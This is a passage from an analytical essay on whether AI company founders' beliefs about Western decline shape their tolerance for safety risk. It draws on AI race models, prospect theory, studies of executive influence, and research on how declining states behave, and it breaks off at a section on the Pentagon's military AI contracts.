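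Even if leaders sincerely believe what they say about decline, that would not show that their beliefs affect their companies' decisions. Musk has feared AI for years but still builds it. Andreessen's certainty can change a testing schedule only if the companies he invests in listen to him. Pérez-Urbina did not try to measure how the texts affected anyone's decisions. He ends by asking others to compare leaders' words with their companies' lobbying, product design and investment, including whether Anthropic's products reflect its safety policy.

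## How a belief in decline could change a safety decision

A belief in decline could make delay look worse, make a rival's victory look worse or closer, or make a gamble feel like a way out of a loss. It could also affect safety decisions indirectly, through how a leader interprets events and whom a founder hires. What would make a company slow down depends on which of these mechanisms is at work.

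### The value of waiting

A hypothetical company with no rivals must decide whether to build a dangerous AI system. If a safe success is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the probability of catastrophe is r, then building is worth 1 − r on average. Waiting is worth w, which is between 0 and 1. A company that wants the best average outcome will build if r is below 1 − w.

In an invented example, a builder who thinks life without the new system would be nearly as good as life with it might set w at 0.95 and accept a risk of up to 5%. If the same builder comes to believe that the country is decaying, w might fall to 0.70, and the limit would rise to 30%. Thiel's case for trying AI as an escape from stagnation has roughly this form.

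The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar calculation in years of life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. Since 40 is about 3% of 1,400, launching it raises life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, not the future generations that extinction would prevent. In his argument, ordinary ageing and death are enough to make waiting look bad, without any belief in decline, so a high risk tolerance is not a sign that someone thinks the West is failing.

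Most people who want to slow AI down want time for safety research rather than a permanent halt. A builder therefore has to compare how much safer another year of research would make the launch with the risk of some other catastrophe during that year. Suppose the research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%. Waiting is worthwhile if the risk of another catastrophe is 1%, but not if it is 4%. Someone who believes in rapid decline thinks this risk is high, and so will wait only for larger gains in safety.

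But a belief in decline does not always raise the risk a builder will accept. If decline would reduce the benefits of AI in the same proportion as the value of life without AI, the builder still accepts only a 5% risk. The belief increases risk tolerance only in someone who thinks AI would reverse the decline. That condition fits the stagnation narrative well, because AI is expected to bring growth. It fits the lost-will narrative less well, because a country that has lost the will to defend itself may not use better weapons.

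### Enmity and the perceived lead

If a company in a race waits to build, a rival may build instead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this situation. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

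A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who builds the safe AI if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival building one is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

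Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the difference between them the lead. The stronger team would like to be completely safe, but the weaker one can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. If the leader's safety is s, the weaker team has to go below s − lead to win, so its chance of a safe success is at most s − lead. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

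s − lead ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ lead ÷ e.

The leader picks the highest level of safety that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The leader's safety depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, so halving the lead reduces safety as much as doubling the enmity. Real companies also have to guess how far ahead they are. If a leader with an enmity of 0.5 has a lead of 0.2, but both it and its rival believe the lead is only 0.1, that mistaken belief alone raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

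The narratives affect different parts of this formula. The rivalry narrative raises enmity directly. The lost-will narrative can shrink the perceived lead, because a country whose engineers refuse to work on defence will seem easier to catch. Stagnation at home can shrink it too, but someone who worries only about slow growth has no reason to feel more enmity. The Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" is a precedent for an enmity of 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

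Enmity can also come from commercial interests rather than ideology. A company that would lose most of its revenue to a competitor has a strong reason to mind losing, whatever its chief executive thinks about civilisation. The formula gives the same result for either source of enmity, so one cannot tell from a low level of safety which source produced it.

Armstrong and his co-authors also asked what happens when teams know less about each other. With two teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

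| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 25% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Both capabilities | 30% | 52% |

Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a team that knows its rival is close. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters compared with risk-taking.

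### Later race models

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck by adding a quantity called decisiveness, which measures how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. As decisiveness grows without limit, their model gives the original result, with safety equal to lead divided by enmity. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states choose to be careful. The race is then safer if states also know their rival's capability than if they know only their own, because states that find they are far apart compete less. In the main simulation, this extra knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness is high.

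A founder who is certain that a few months' lead will decide the contest has more reason to cut corners than one who expects luck and imitation to reduce that advantage, even if both dislike the rival equally. Emery-Xu and his co-authors warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add needless risk in this way. They also describe how misjudging a rival's lead can drive a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time the United States learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

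Being behind makes a competitor reckless only under some conditions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its risks. A laggard with little capability, or one that is only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard facing a bitter rival deploys it before understanding the risks. The decline narrative most likely to encourage risk is therefore one in which the West is losing but could still win. A founder who thinks the contest is already lost may give up, like the "dying empire" founders whom Karp and Zamiska describe.

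Companies can also watch each other and change speed, which the earlier models leave out. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms advance their AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can restrain themselves out of self-interest. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects of the other. A chief executive convinced that a rival will never stop could start a race that both firms would rather have avoided.

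Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors found ignorance safest. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level only once, so they can use information only to decide when to gamble. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to a rival's cheating once they see it, but secrecy lets the rival build a larger lead before they do.

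None of this requires anyone to believe in decline. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. With inputs chosen to illustrate the problem, they rush in 18 months through the period in which AI takes over AI research. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan then separates three motives for speed:

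- A company wants its reward sooner rather than later.
- It bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.
- Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the prize.

If only the first two motives were at work, a company would accept another month's delay to reduce danger by just 0.75 points on Gan's scale. At racing speed, each month of delay would reduce danger by 8.3 points, yet the companies still refuse to wait. Gan attributes the rest of their haste to the contest for the prize.

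The apparently strong support for competition over ideology follows largely from how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumed a racing speed and then adjusted the strength of competition until companies would choose that speed, so whatever the other two motives could not explain counted as competition. If some real haste came from a founder's fear of national decline, this method would count that as competition too. Gan does show that commercial rivalry could be enough to produce a dangerous race, so the fact that companies are racing is not in itself evidence that their leaders' beliefs matter.

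### Loss framing

A leader in these models weighs outcomes the same way however they are described, but real people do not. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory to describe how people choose between gambles. They argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as what they have now or what they feel they ought to have. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, but the pain grows more slowly as the loss gets larger. Someone who faces a certain loss is therefore often willing to risk a bigger one for a chance of losing nothing.

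A story of decline can make waiting look like a certain loss. For the builder described earlier, waiting is worth 0.70 and success is worth 1. If the reference point is the present, building offers a possible gain of 0.30 and a possible loss of 0.70. If it is the flourishing country that ought to exist, worth 1, waiting means a certain loss of 0.30, while building offers a chance to lose nothing. Tversky and Kahneman's fuller 1992 version of the theory uses values estimated from people's choices about money. With those values, the builder accepts a risk of just under 9% when judging from the present and about 33% when judging from the flourishing country, even though the odds and outcomes are the same.

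But the theory can also predict caution. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why they buy insurance. If the decline seems slight, so that waiting is worth 0.95, the same values give a limit of about 2.5% for someone who feels the loss, half of what the simple rule allows. Loss framing should therefore increase risk-taking mainly among leaders who think the decline is severe. It is also unclear whether values taken from small bets about money apply to extinction at all.

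Evidence from races is hard to interpret because being behind changes incentives as well as feelings. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. Loss framing could explain this, but the players may also have sensibly calculated that they could still win only by gambling.

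### How leaders read events and founders hire

A belief can also change what a leader thinks is happening. According to upper echelons theory, executives cannot take in everything that bears on a decision, so they act on their own interpretation of the situation. Their experience and values affect which reports they notice, how they interpret them and which options they consider. In restating the theory, Hambrick emphasised that executives' personal outlook should matter more when they have more discretion and when their jobs are so demanding that they fall back on mental shortcuts. The founders of AI companies often meet both conditions.

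Suppose a safety test gives an ambiguous result in the same week that a Chinese laboratory releases an impressive model. One chief executive takes the result as a warning about the company's own system and thinks the Chinese model is probably a good copy of American work. Another thinks the test was flawed and the lead over China is vanishing. They could have the same values and tolerance for risk and still make opposite decisions because they disagree about the facts. The theory implies that a belief in decline will affect decisions most where the evidence is unclear, and less as tests become more reliable.

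Founders can influence decisions that they never see. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organisations tend to keep features from the period when they were founded, which later researchers called imprinting. Hiring is one way this happens. A founder chooses the first employees partly for their outlook, and they choose the next ones. Together they settle what counts as good work, who gets promoted and how long a review should take. People who disagree tend to leave, as Karp invited opponents of Palantir's military work to do. Eventually an engineer may treat a two-week test as normal without having any opinion about whether the West is in decline.

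Imprinting and selection overlap, but they differ on the founder's role. If a founder's convictions determined whom the company hired, they shaped its conduct indirectly. But if like-minded people would have gathered at any company in that business, the founder's beliefs made little difference. Early hiring records could help distinguish the two cases, especially if they show that the founder turned down strong candidates because of their views.

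Employees can resist a founder's beliefs as well as pass them on. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A company that recruits people by promising to take danger seriously may later find it harder to abandon caution.

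### Should someone who fears both decline and AI slow down?

The argument so far applies to leaders who fear decline most. But a leader who believes both that the West is failing and that AI could kill everyone, as Musk seems to, has a good reason to slow down.

The value of waiting (w) depends on how bad catastrophe would be as well as on how bad decline would be, because it measures where waiting falls on a scale from catastrophe to safe success. Suppose that a builder with a w of 0.70 has been thinking of catastrophe as a national disaster, and then concludes that it would mean extinction. Decline would still be much better than extinction, so the distance between catastrophe and waiting grows. If it becomes about eight times as large, w rises to 0.95, and the builder again accepts only a 5% chance of catastrophe.

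Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about governments in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. A state can lose more if it loses control of AI than it would gain by winning. If that loss seems small, both states race, especially when they are close together. If it seems large enough, both pause out of self-interest. In some cases in between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, while in others the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing. By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security only by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for catastrophe, so a state that pauses alone always ends up less secure.

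Fear of AI can also be an argument for developing it faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead and then use part of it for safety at the critical moment. The model of Armstrong and his co-authors partly supports him, since a larger lead allows more safety. But they treat the lead as given, while Aschenbrenner wants to gain it by racing, and the rival may speed up in response. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that his plan assumes China would not attack first and Washington would want to use its lead for safety. Observers can check whether a company is racing for Aschenbrenner's reason, because such a company should slow down once it is clearly ahead. If it never thinks its lead is large enough, it is probably racing for another reason.

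### Do the competitors want to slow down at all?

In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued that many AI developers do not believe in the risks, and that some may not care about them. This contradicts race models, which usually portray developers as people who would like to be careful but fear losing. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, the unconcerned developers would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting people who want to win. He expected AI progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the field. Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion, since it justifies working at a company that competes at the frontier, and his wife co-founded Anthropic.

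If he is right, a belief in decline explains less than the earlier mechanisms suggest, because it can change the decision only for people who take the risk of catastrophe seriously enough to hesitate. A leader who puts that risk near zero will build whether w is 0.95 or 0.70. Andreessen, who sees no such danger, doesn't need to think society is stagnating to oppose a pause.

Suppose the race model is changed so that the weaker team sees no danger and takes no precautions. A cautious leader can then stay in front only if its safety is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2, it lowers its safety to 0.2 even if it feels almost no enmity, because letting the other team win would mean certain disaster. A team with an enmity of 1 would choose the same level of safety. A founder who reduces safety might therefore be reacting to a competitor who is reckless, or only seems so, rather than acting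 out of fear for the West.

Karnofsky's description fit the industry less well by the autumn of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American AI developers increasingly thought they might soon need to slow down, but that no company could do so alone. In September Amodei called for slowing the frontier, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. This is much closer to the situation in the models. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had argued in July for spreading powerful AI widely, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Supporting a slowdown also commits a company to little until someone proposes a binding one. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but, as Gan points out, it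 sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

### Predictions that separate the mechanisms

The mechanisms can all produce the same hasty release, but they predict different responses when a company's circumstances change.

| Mechanism | The foreign rival verifiably stops | The company's lead grows | The founder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value of waiting | Little change if the fear is stagnation | Little change | Policy follows the successor's view of decline |
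| Enmity and perceived lead | The company slows, unless other rivals are close | The company takes more precautions | Policy follows the successor's view of the rival |
| Loss framing | The company slows only if the leader stops feeling a loss | The company slows if being ahead feels like recovery | Policy follows the successor's reference point |
| The leader's reading of events | The leader doubts the verification | The leader underestimates the lead | A successor may read the same evidence differently |
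| Imprinting through hiring | Response depends on what the staff believe | Response depends on what the staff believe | Little change until the staff change |

Leaders' attitudes to technologies without a foreign rival can also help show whether they are impatient because they see little value in waiting or because they are hostile to a rival. A leader who fears stagnation should also be willing to accept more risk in medicine or nuclear power, and object to slow regulators there as much as in AI, whereas one who mainly fears China should be impatient only where China might win.

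Loss framing is the only one of these mechanisms in which wording alone can change a decision. If a leader accepts a gamble described as a way to recover lost greatness but refuses the same gamble described as a chance of further progress, neither the value of waiting nor enmity can explain the difference. Researchers can test this directly in an experiment, but company records will seldom show it because a board almost never considers the same decision twice in different words.

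## Studies and experiments on leaders' beliefs and risk-taking

Nobody seems to have directly measured whether executives who believe in decline take more risks. Researchers have studied related questions, such as whether changing the wording of a choice makes people take more risks, whether individual executives change what their companies do, and whether executives' politics show in company policy. Political scientists have also studied how declining states behave.

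### Wording and risk

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other group could accept 400 certain deaths or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Both groups faced the same outcomes, but 72% of the first group chose the certain option and only 22% of the second did.

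Later studies found the same pattern, but weaker. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and reported in 2014 that the effect was about half its original size. Anton Kühberger's 1998 review of 136 papers on framing found a small to moderate effect on average. David Mandel disputed the meaning of the effect in 2014, arguing that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option more attractive than the experimenters intended. When he specified that exactly 200 would be saved, the effect disappeared.

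Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave similar problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found in 2018 that framing also strongly affected the risks they chose. Jona Linde and Barbara Vis found that Dutch members of parliament deviated from simple calculation in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people.

The most relevant study of business leaders dates from 1980. Dan Laughhunn, John Payne and Roy Crum reported that about 70% of the managers they tested preferred to gamble when returns fell below target, but most switched to caution when one of the possible losses was ruinous. If AI executives behave the same way, framing a choice in terms of losses should make them gamble only if they don't think the gamble could end in ruin.

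These experiments isolate the effect of wording by keeping the outcomes identical. A decline narrative rewords a choice but also includes the factual claim that the country will be worse off if nobody acts. Someone who believes this and takes a risk may be responding to the claim rather than the wording.

### AI as a contest with China

Talk of an AI race with China may plausibly weaken public support for AI safety rules, but few experiments have tested this. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came close in 2018, when they surveyed 2,000 Americans and showed some of them short messages about an AI arms race with China. They then asked about military investment and cooperation with China, but not about rules for companies.

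Surveys can at least show which attitudes go together. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of hawkishness was associated with 0.17 points more support for military AI. The most hawkish respondents would therefore score about one point higher than the least hawkish, other things being equal. Believing that AI benefits society was much more strongly associated with support, at 0.45 points.

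Other results fit poorly with the idea that fear of a failing world order leads people to support military AI. Jungherr and colleagues found that people with more confidence in the international order supported it more, the opposite of what they had predicted. Each extra point of confidence went with 0.10 points more support. Trust in China had no clear association with support in any of the nine countries. Distrust of Russia did go with greater support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, so distrust of a rival may raise support mainly when people see that rival as a direct threat.

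People who saw more danger in AI also supported its military use slightly more, again contrary to the prediction. They may think that if other states are going to build a dangerous technology anyway, the danger is a reason to have it too. Karp reasons this way in his 2023 essay, where he concedes the risks of military AI but argues for going ahead. Or some respondents may simply think AI is important, and so rate both its benefits and its risks highly. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate these explanations.

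Support for military AI doesn't imply opposition to safety rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and asked them to choose one proposal from each pair of proposed regulations. The proposals varied at random in whether safety or innovation came first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. Left-right ideology predicted neither support for regulating AI nor the kind of regulation people preferred, but people who thought AI was risky supported regulation more strongly.

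This is a reason to doubt that a leader's general politics reveal much about their attitude to AI rules. It is weaker evidence about decline narratives, because people on the left and the right can both believe that their country is failing. The survey also found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did, but were more likely to want governments in charge rather than technology companies. Even these respondents are mostly ordinary professionals, whose income doesn't depend on how fast a company releases AI models.

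### Do individual executives matter?

A leader's beliefs can affect a company only if it matters who leads it. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tested this by following about 500 senior managers who had each worked for at least three years at two or more large American companies. If a manager's companies behaved in similarly unusual ways while the manager worked there, the manager probably influenced that behaviour.

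The researchers first measured how much of the variation in companies' policies they could explain using size, profits and other characteristics, including lasting differences between companies. Adding the managers' identities raised the explained share by more than four percentage points on average. The share rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, but only from 39% to 41% for debt. Older generations of chief executives tended to be more cautious, and managers with business degrees more aggressive.

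Bertrand and Schoar did not claim that managers caused these differences. A board that has already decided to expand may hire a manager known for buying other companies, who then carries out the policy but is not the reason for it. The same problem makes it hard to distinguish a founder's influence from the effect of like-minded people joining the company.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to repeat the study and mostly found weaker results. When they randomly assigned managers to companies where those managers had never worked, the fictitious careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. Much of the apparent effect of style could therefore come from the statistical method. Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, replied that this test can mislead when few managers change companies, because shuffling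 their careers may then leave the results unchanged even if managers do matter. Carow recommends keeping the method but first checking on simulated data whether the test could detect a real effect.

A similar dispute concerns profits. Many studies have estimated the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in company performance associated with who is chief executive. Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that chance inflates these estimates. In his data the CEO effect was 17.7%. When he replaced the companies' profits with random numbers, the estimated effect was still 13.3%. He concluded that only about 4% to 5% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

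Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the calculation and showed why random numbers produce an effect. They had 20,348 annual results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives. Giving every chief executive a separate average adds 2,228 averages to a model that already has one for each company. A few years of random numbers seldom average exactly zero, so each executive looks slightly better or worse than the others. In pure noise, the extra averages should explain about 2,228 ÷ 20,347 of the variation, or 11%, which is what they found. A standard correction for the number of averages removes this false effect, as does a multilevel model, which accounts for the grouping of executives within companies and companies within industries.

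| Calculation | CEO effect with real profits | CEO effect with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, original study | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Standard method, repeated | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Repeated, with the correction | 13.0% | 0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that better methods still mistake luck for a chief executive's effect under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects companies. For example, a lucky contract could raise profits for several years, and a model might credit all of them to whoever was chief executive at the time. The better methods work on random numbers without this persistence, but that doesn't settle how much of the chief executive effect measured in real companies is luck.

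Fitza's objection matters less for safety than for profits, which a chief executive can't directly choose. Even if luck explained most differences in performance, leaders could still have a large influence on decisions such as whether to postpone a release.

The best evidence on whether leaders' own styles shape company decisions comes from departures unrelated to the company's affairs, such as sudden deaths. If leaders impose their styles, policy should change unusually often after these departures. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found that it did not. An earlier version, summarised in *Managers Who Lack Style* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011), used data on 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. Policy did change unusually often after other departures, and more so when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. This suggests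 that executives have different styles, but that boards know those styles when they choose leaders and change leaders when they want a change of policy.

This result may not apply to a company whose founders control the vote, because its board has little power to replace them with someone with a different style.

### Executives' politics and company policy

Several studies use political donations to measure what executives believe. Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, examined the donations 249 chief executives made in the ten years before they took the job, when it could not yet have shaped their politics. Companies led by liberal chief executives made greater advances in social responsibility, which includes the treatment of employees and the environment. The difference was larger when the chief executive had more power.

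Liberal chief executives' commitment to social responsibility depended less on financial results. In an extract published by Social Science Space (2013), the researchers describe conservative chief executives as "fair weather supporters" of social responsibility, who cut back on it when times are poor. If safety work at AI companies follows the same pattern, a leader's values will show most clearly when money is short. However, other researchers have not always found that a chief executive's politics predicts a company's social responsibility.

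In *Politics and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Di Giuli and Kostovetsky (2012) studied founders as well as chief executives and directors. Companies whose founders were Democrats had higher social responsibility ratings than those whose founders were Republicans. They estimated that Democratic-leaning companies spent about $20 million a year more on social responsibility than Republican-leaning ones, or about 10% of net income. If that spending brought no commercial return, it would be evidence that leaders were acting on their beliefs rather than self-interest, but it may have helped the companies attract customers and staff.

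Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that Republican executives take fewer risks, even though several of the loudest advocates of fast AI development are on the political right. Hutton, Jiang and Kumar (2014), in *Corporate Policies of Republican Managers*, matched 49,722 political donations to 5,183 senior managers at large American companies between 1992 and 2008. They scored each company from 0 to 1 on how consistently its five best-paid managers donated only to Republicans.

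Companies with higher scores borrowed less and invested more cautiously. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies, had debt 0.55 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 21.4% of assets. Spending on research and development was about 10% lower, and share prices were slightly less volatile. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that companies with Republican-leaning chief executives were also more cautious in their accounting.

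Hutton and colleagues then looked at how companies responded to two shocks. In the six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Republican chief executives cut investment by 0.76 percentage points a quarter more than others did. After the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, they cut it by 0.35 points more. Both events made the future more uncertain, and the more conservative leaders responded more cautiously, even when the shock was an attack on their country.

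The researchers also examined 2,060 changes of chief executive. When a strongly Republican chief executive replaced one who was not Republican, debt fell by 1.3 percentage points. In the 69 cases where the previous leader had died, the estimated fall was larger, at 5.1 points, but so uncertain that it could have been chance. Selection could still play a part after a death, because the board chooses the successor. Managers with strong Republican leanings tended to work at, and move to, companies with similar politics.

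Donations are a rough measure of belief. Only about a fifth of the managers made any, and the study counted those who gave nothing as not Republican. Among 640 chief executives who had stated their party, the correlation between the donation score and the stated party was 0.44. The financial results measure risks to the company and its shareholders, whereas AI safety is mostly about risks to other people. A leader might avoid debt while accepting a high chance of harm to the public. Lower research spending is an ambiguous sign of caution at an AI company, because the research budget pays for safety work as well as more powerful models.

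Living through bad times may also make leaders more cautious. Schoar and Zuo found that chief executives who began their careers in a recession later borrowed less and invested less in equipment and research. A recession differs from civilisational decline, and these executives had experienced hardship rather than adopted a theory about it. Still, the finding is evidence against a simple rule that people who have seen things get worse will take big risks to make them better.

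Employees' politics matter too. According to *Red, blue, and purple firms*, employees' political donations at large American companies predicted advances in social responsibility, especially at companies that relied heavily on skilled people. AI laboratories are an extreme case, so some of what looks like the founder's influence may come from researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. But leaders can also change the views of the people around them. In *Selection or Socialization*, Hudson (2025) studied the politics of top management teams at 823 American companies over 21 years and concluded that executives' views shift mainly through personal influence on one another rather than formal power.

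### Founders, pay and product safety

Founders seem to be more confident than other chief executives, whatever their politics. In 2017, Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen compared the two groups at large American companies. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, and more often made profit forecasts that turned out too high. The way they held on to share options also suggested that they thought the market undervalued their companies. An overconfident leader could therefore release a dangerous product even without a high tolerance for risk.

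The closest evidence on safety itself comes from product recalls. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak found in 2015 that companies that paid their chief executives more in share options later had more product safety problems. Options let their holders gain if the company's value rises without a matching loss if it falls, which encourages risk-taking. This supports the commercial explanation of risk-taking, because it concerns leaders' pay, not their beliefs. The link was weaker for founders, who may care more about the company's long-term reputation or already have most of their wealth in its shares.

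Recalls are an imperfect measure, however, because a company that looks hard for faults and admits them quickly may recall more products than a careless one. The safety incidents that AI companies publish have the same problem, since a long list may mean either that a model is dangerous or that the company is monitoring it closely.

### Do declining states gamble?

In a 2011 study, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent found that most declining great powers retrenched, which means they cut military spending, reduced foreign commitments or relied more on allies. They examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of the largest economies. The state retrenched in 11 to 15 of these cases, depending on how borderline ones are counted. One might expect more recklessness from these governments if believing in decline makes leaders take risks. Six of the states that retrenched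 later recovered their rank, and none of the others did.

Theories of preventive war predict the opposite. A state that expects to become weaker has a reason to fight while it can still win. Jack Levy set out this motive in 1987, and Dale Copeland argued in 2000 that major wars usually begin when a state with great military strength comes to believe its decline will be deep and unavoidable. His main examples include Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growth.

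The two findings conflict less than they seem to. MacDonald and Parent counted states that had already lost rank, but states start preventive wars because they fear a future loss, often before any ranking has changed. Retrenchment could be the usual response to decline, with war a rare but disastrous exception.

The rivalry narrative is closer to the preventive motive, because those who hold it generally think the United States is still ahead in AI and must act before China catches up. But a government that gambles on war risks its own survival, and it can reduce its commitments instead if war looks too dangerous. AI founders can't reduce their country's commitments, and they may profit from the measures they recommend against its decline. The record of states is therefore good evidence that a belief in decline does not always produce recklessness, but a poor guide to how often such a belief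 will make a company reckless.

### From thousands of managers to a few founders

The executive studies may underestimate the influence of founders. Bertrand and Schoar's method works only for managers who have changed companies, so it excludes anyone who founded a company and stayed. The effect of chief executives' politics on their companies' social responsibility was larger when the executives had more power. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* similarly reports that managers with more influence have a larger effect on a company's exposure to market swings. Dessein and Santos's theoretical paper, *Managerial Style and Attention*, argues that managers in complicated environments concentrate on what they already know best, which turns small differences between them into large differences in what their companies do.

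Even so, an average over thousands of managers is weak evidence about any one of them. Hutton and colleagues acknowledge that some Republican managers are known for taking risks, and AI founders and their business are both unusual. Party is also a poor measure of belief in decline. In 2016 Thiel backed Donald Trump and Karp supported Hillary Clinton, so a study based on party would have put them in opposite groups, even though both believed that the West was in trouble.

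Researchers also cannot solve the problem by studying the founders alone, because there are too few of them. In a sample of 12 leaders, the correlation between belief and risk-taking would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual test. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 would require almost 200 leaders. The 12 would not be independent cases either, because several of them have worked together. Researchers would therefore learn more from the founders' individual decisions than from correlations.

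## Company decisions on military use of AI

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Early the next year the Pentagon asked the companies to let it use their AI for any lawful purpose, even for uses their own rules prohibited. Anthropic refused and the other three agreed. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the companies' leaders, because one customer made much the same demand of each company within a few months.

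### The demand and the refusal

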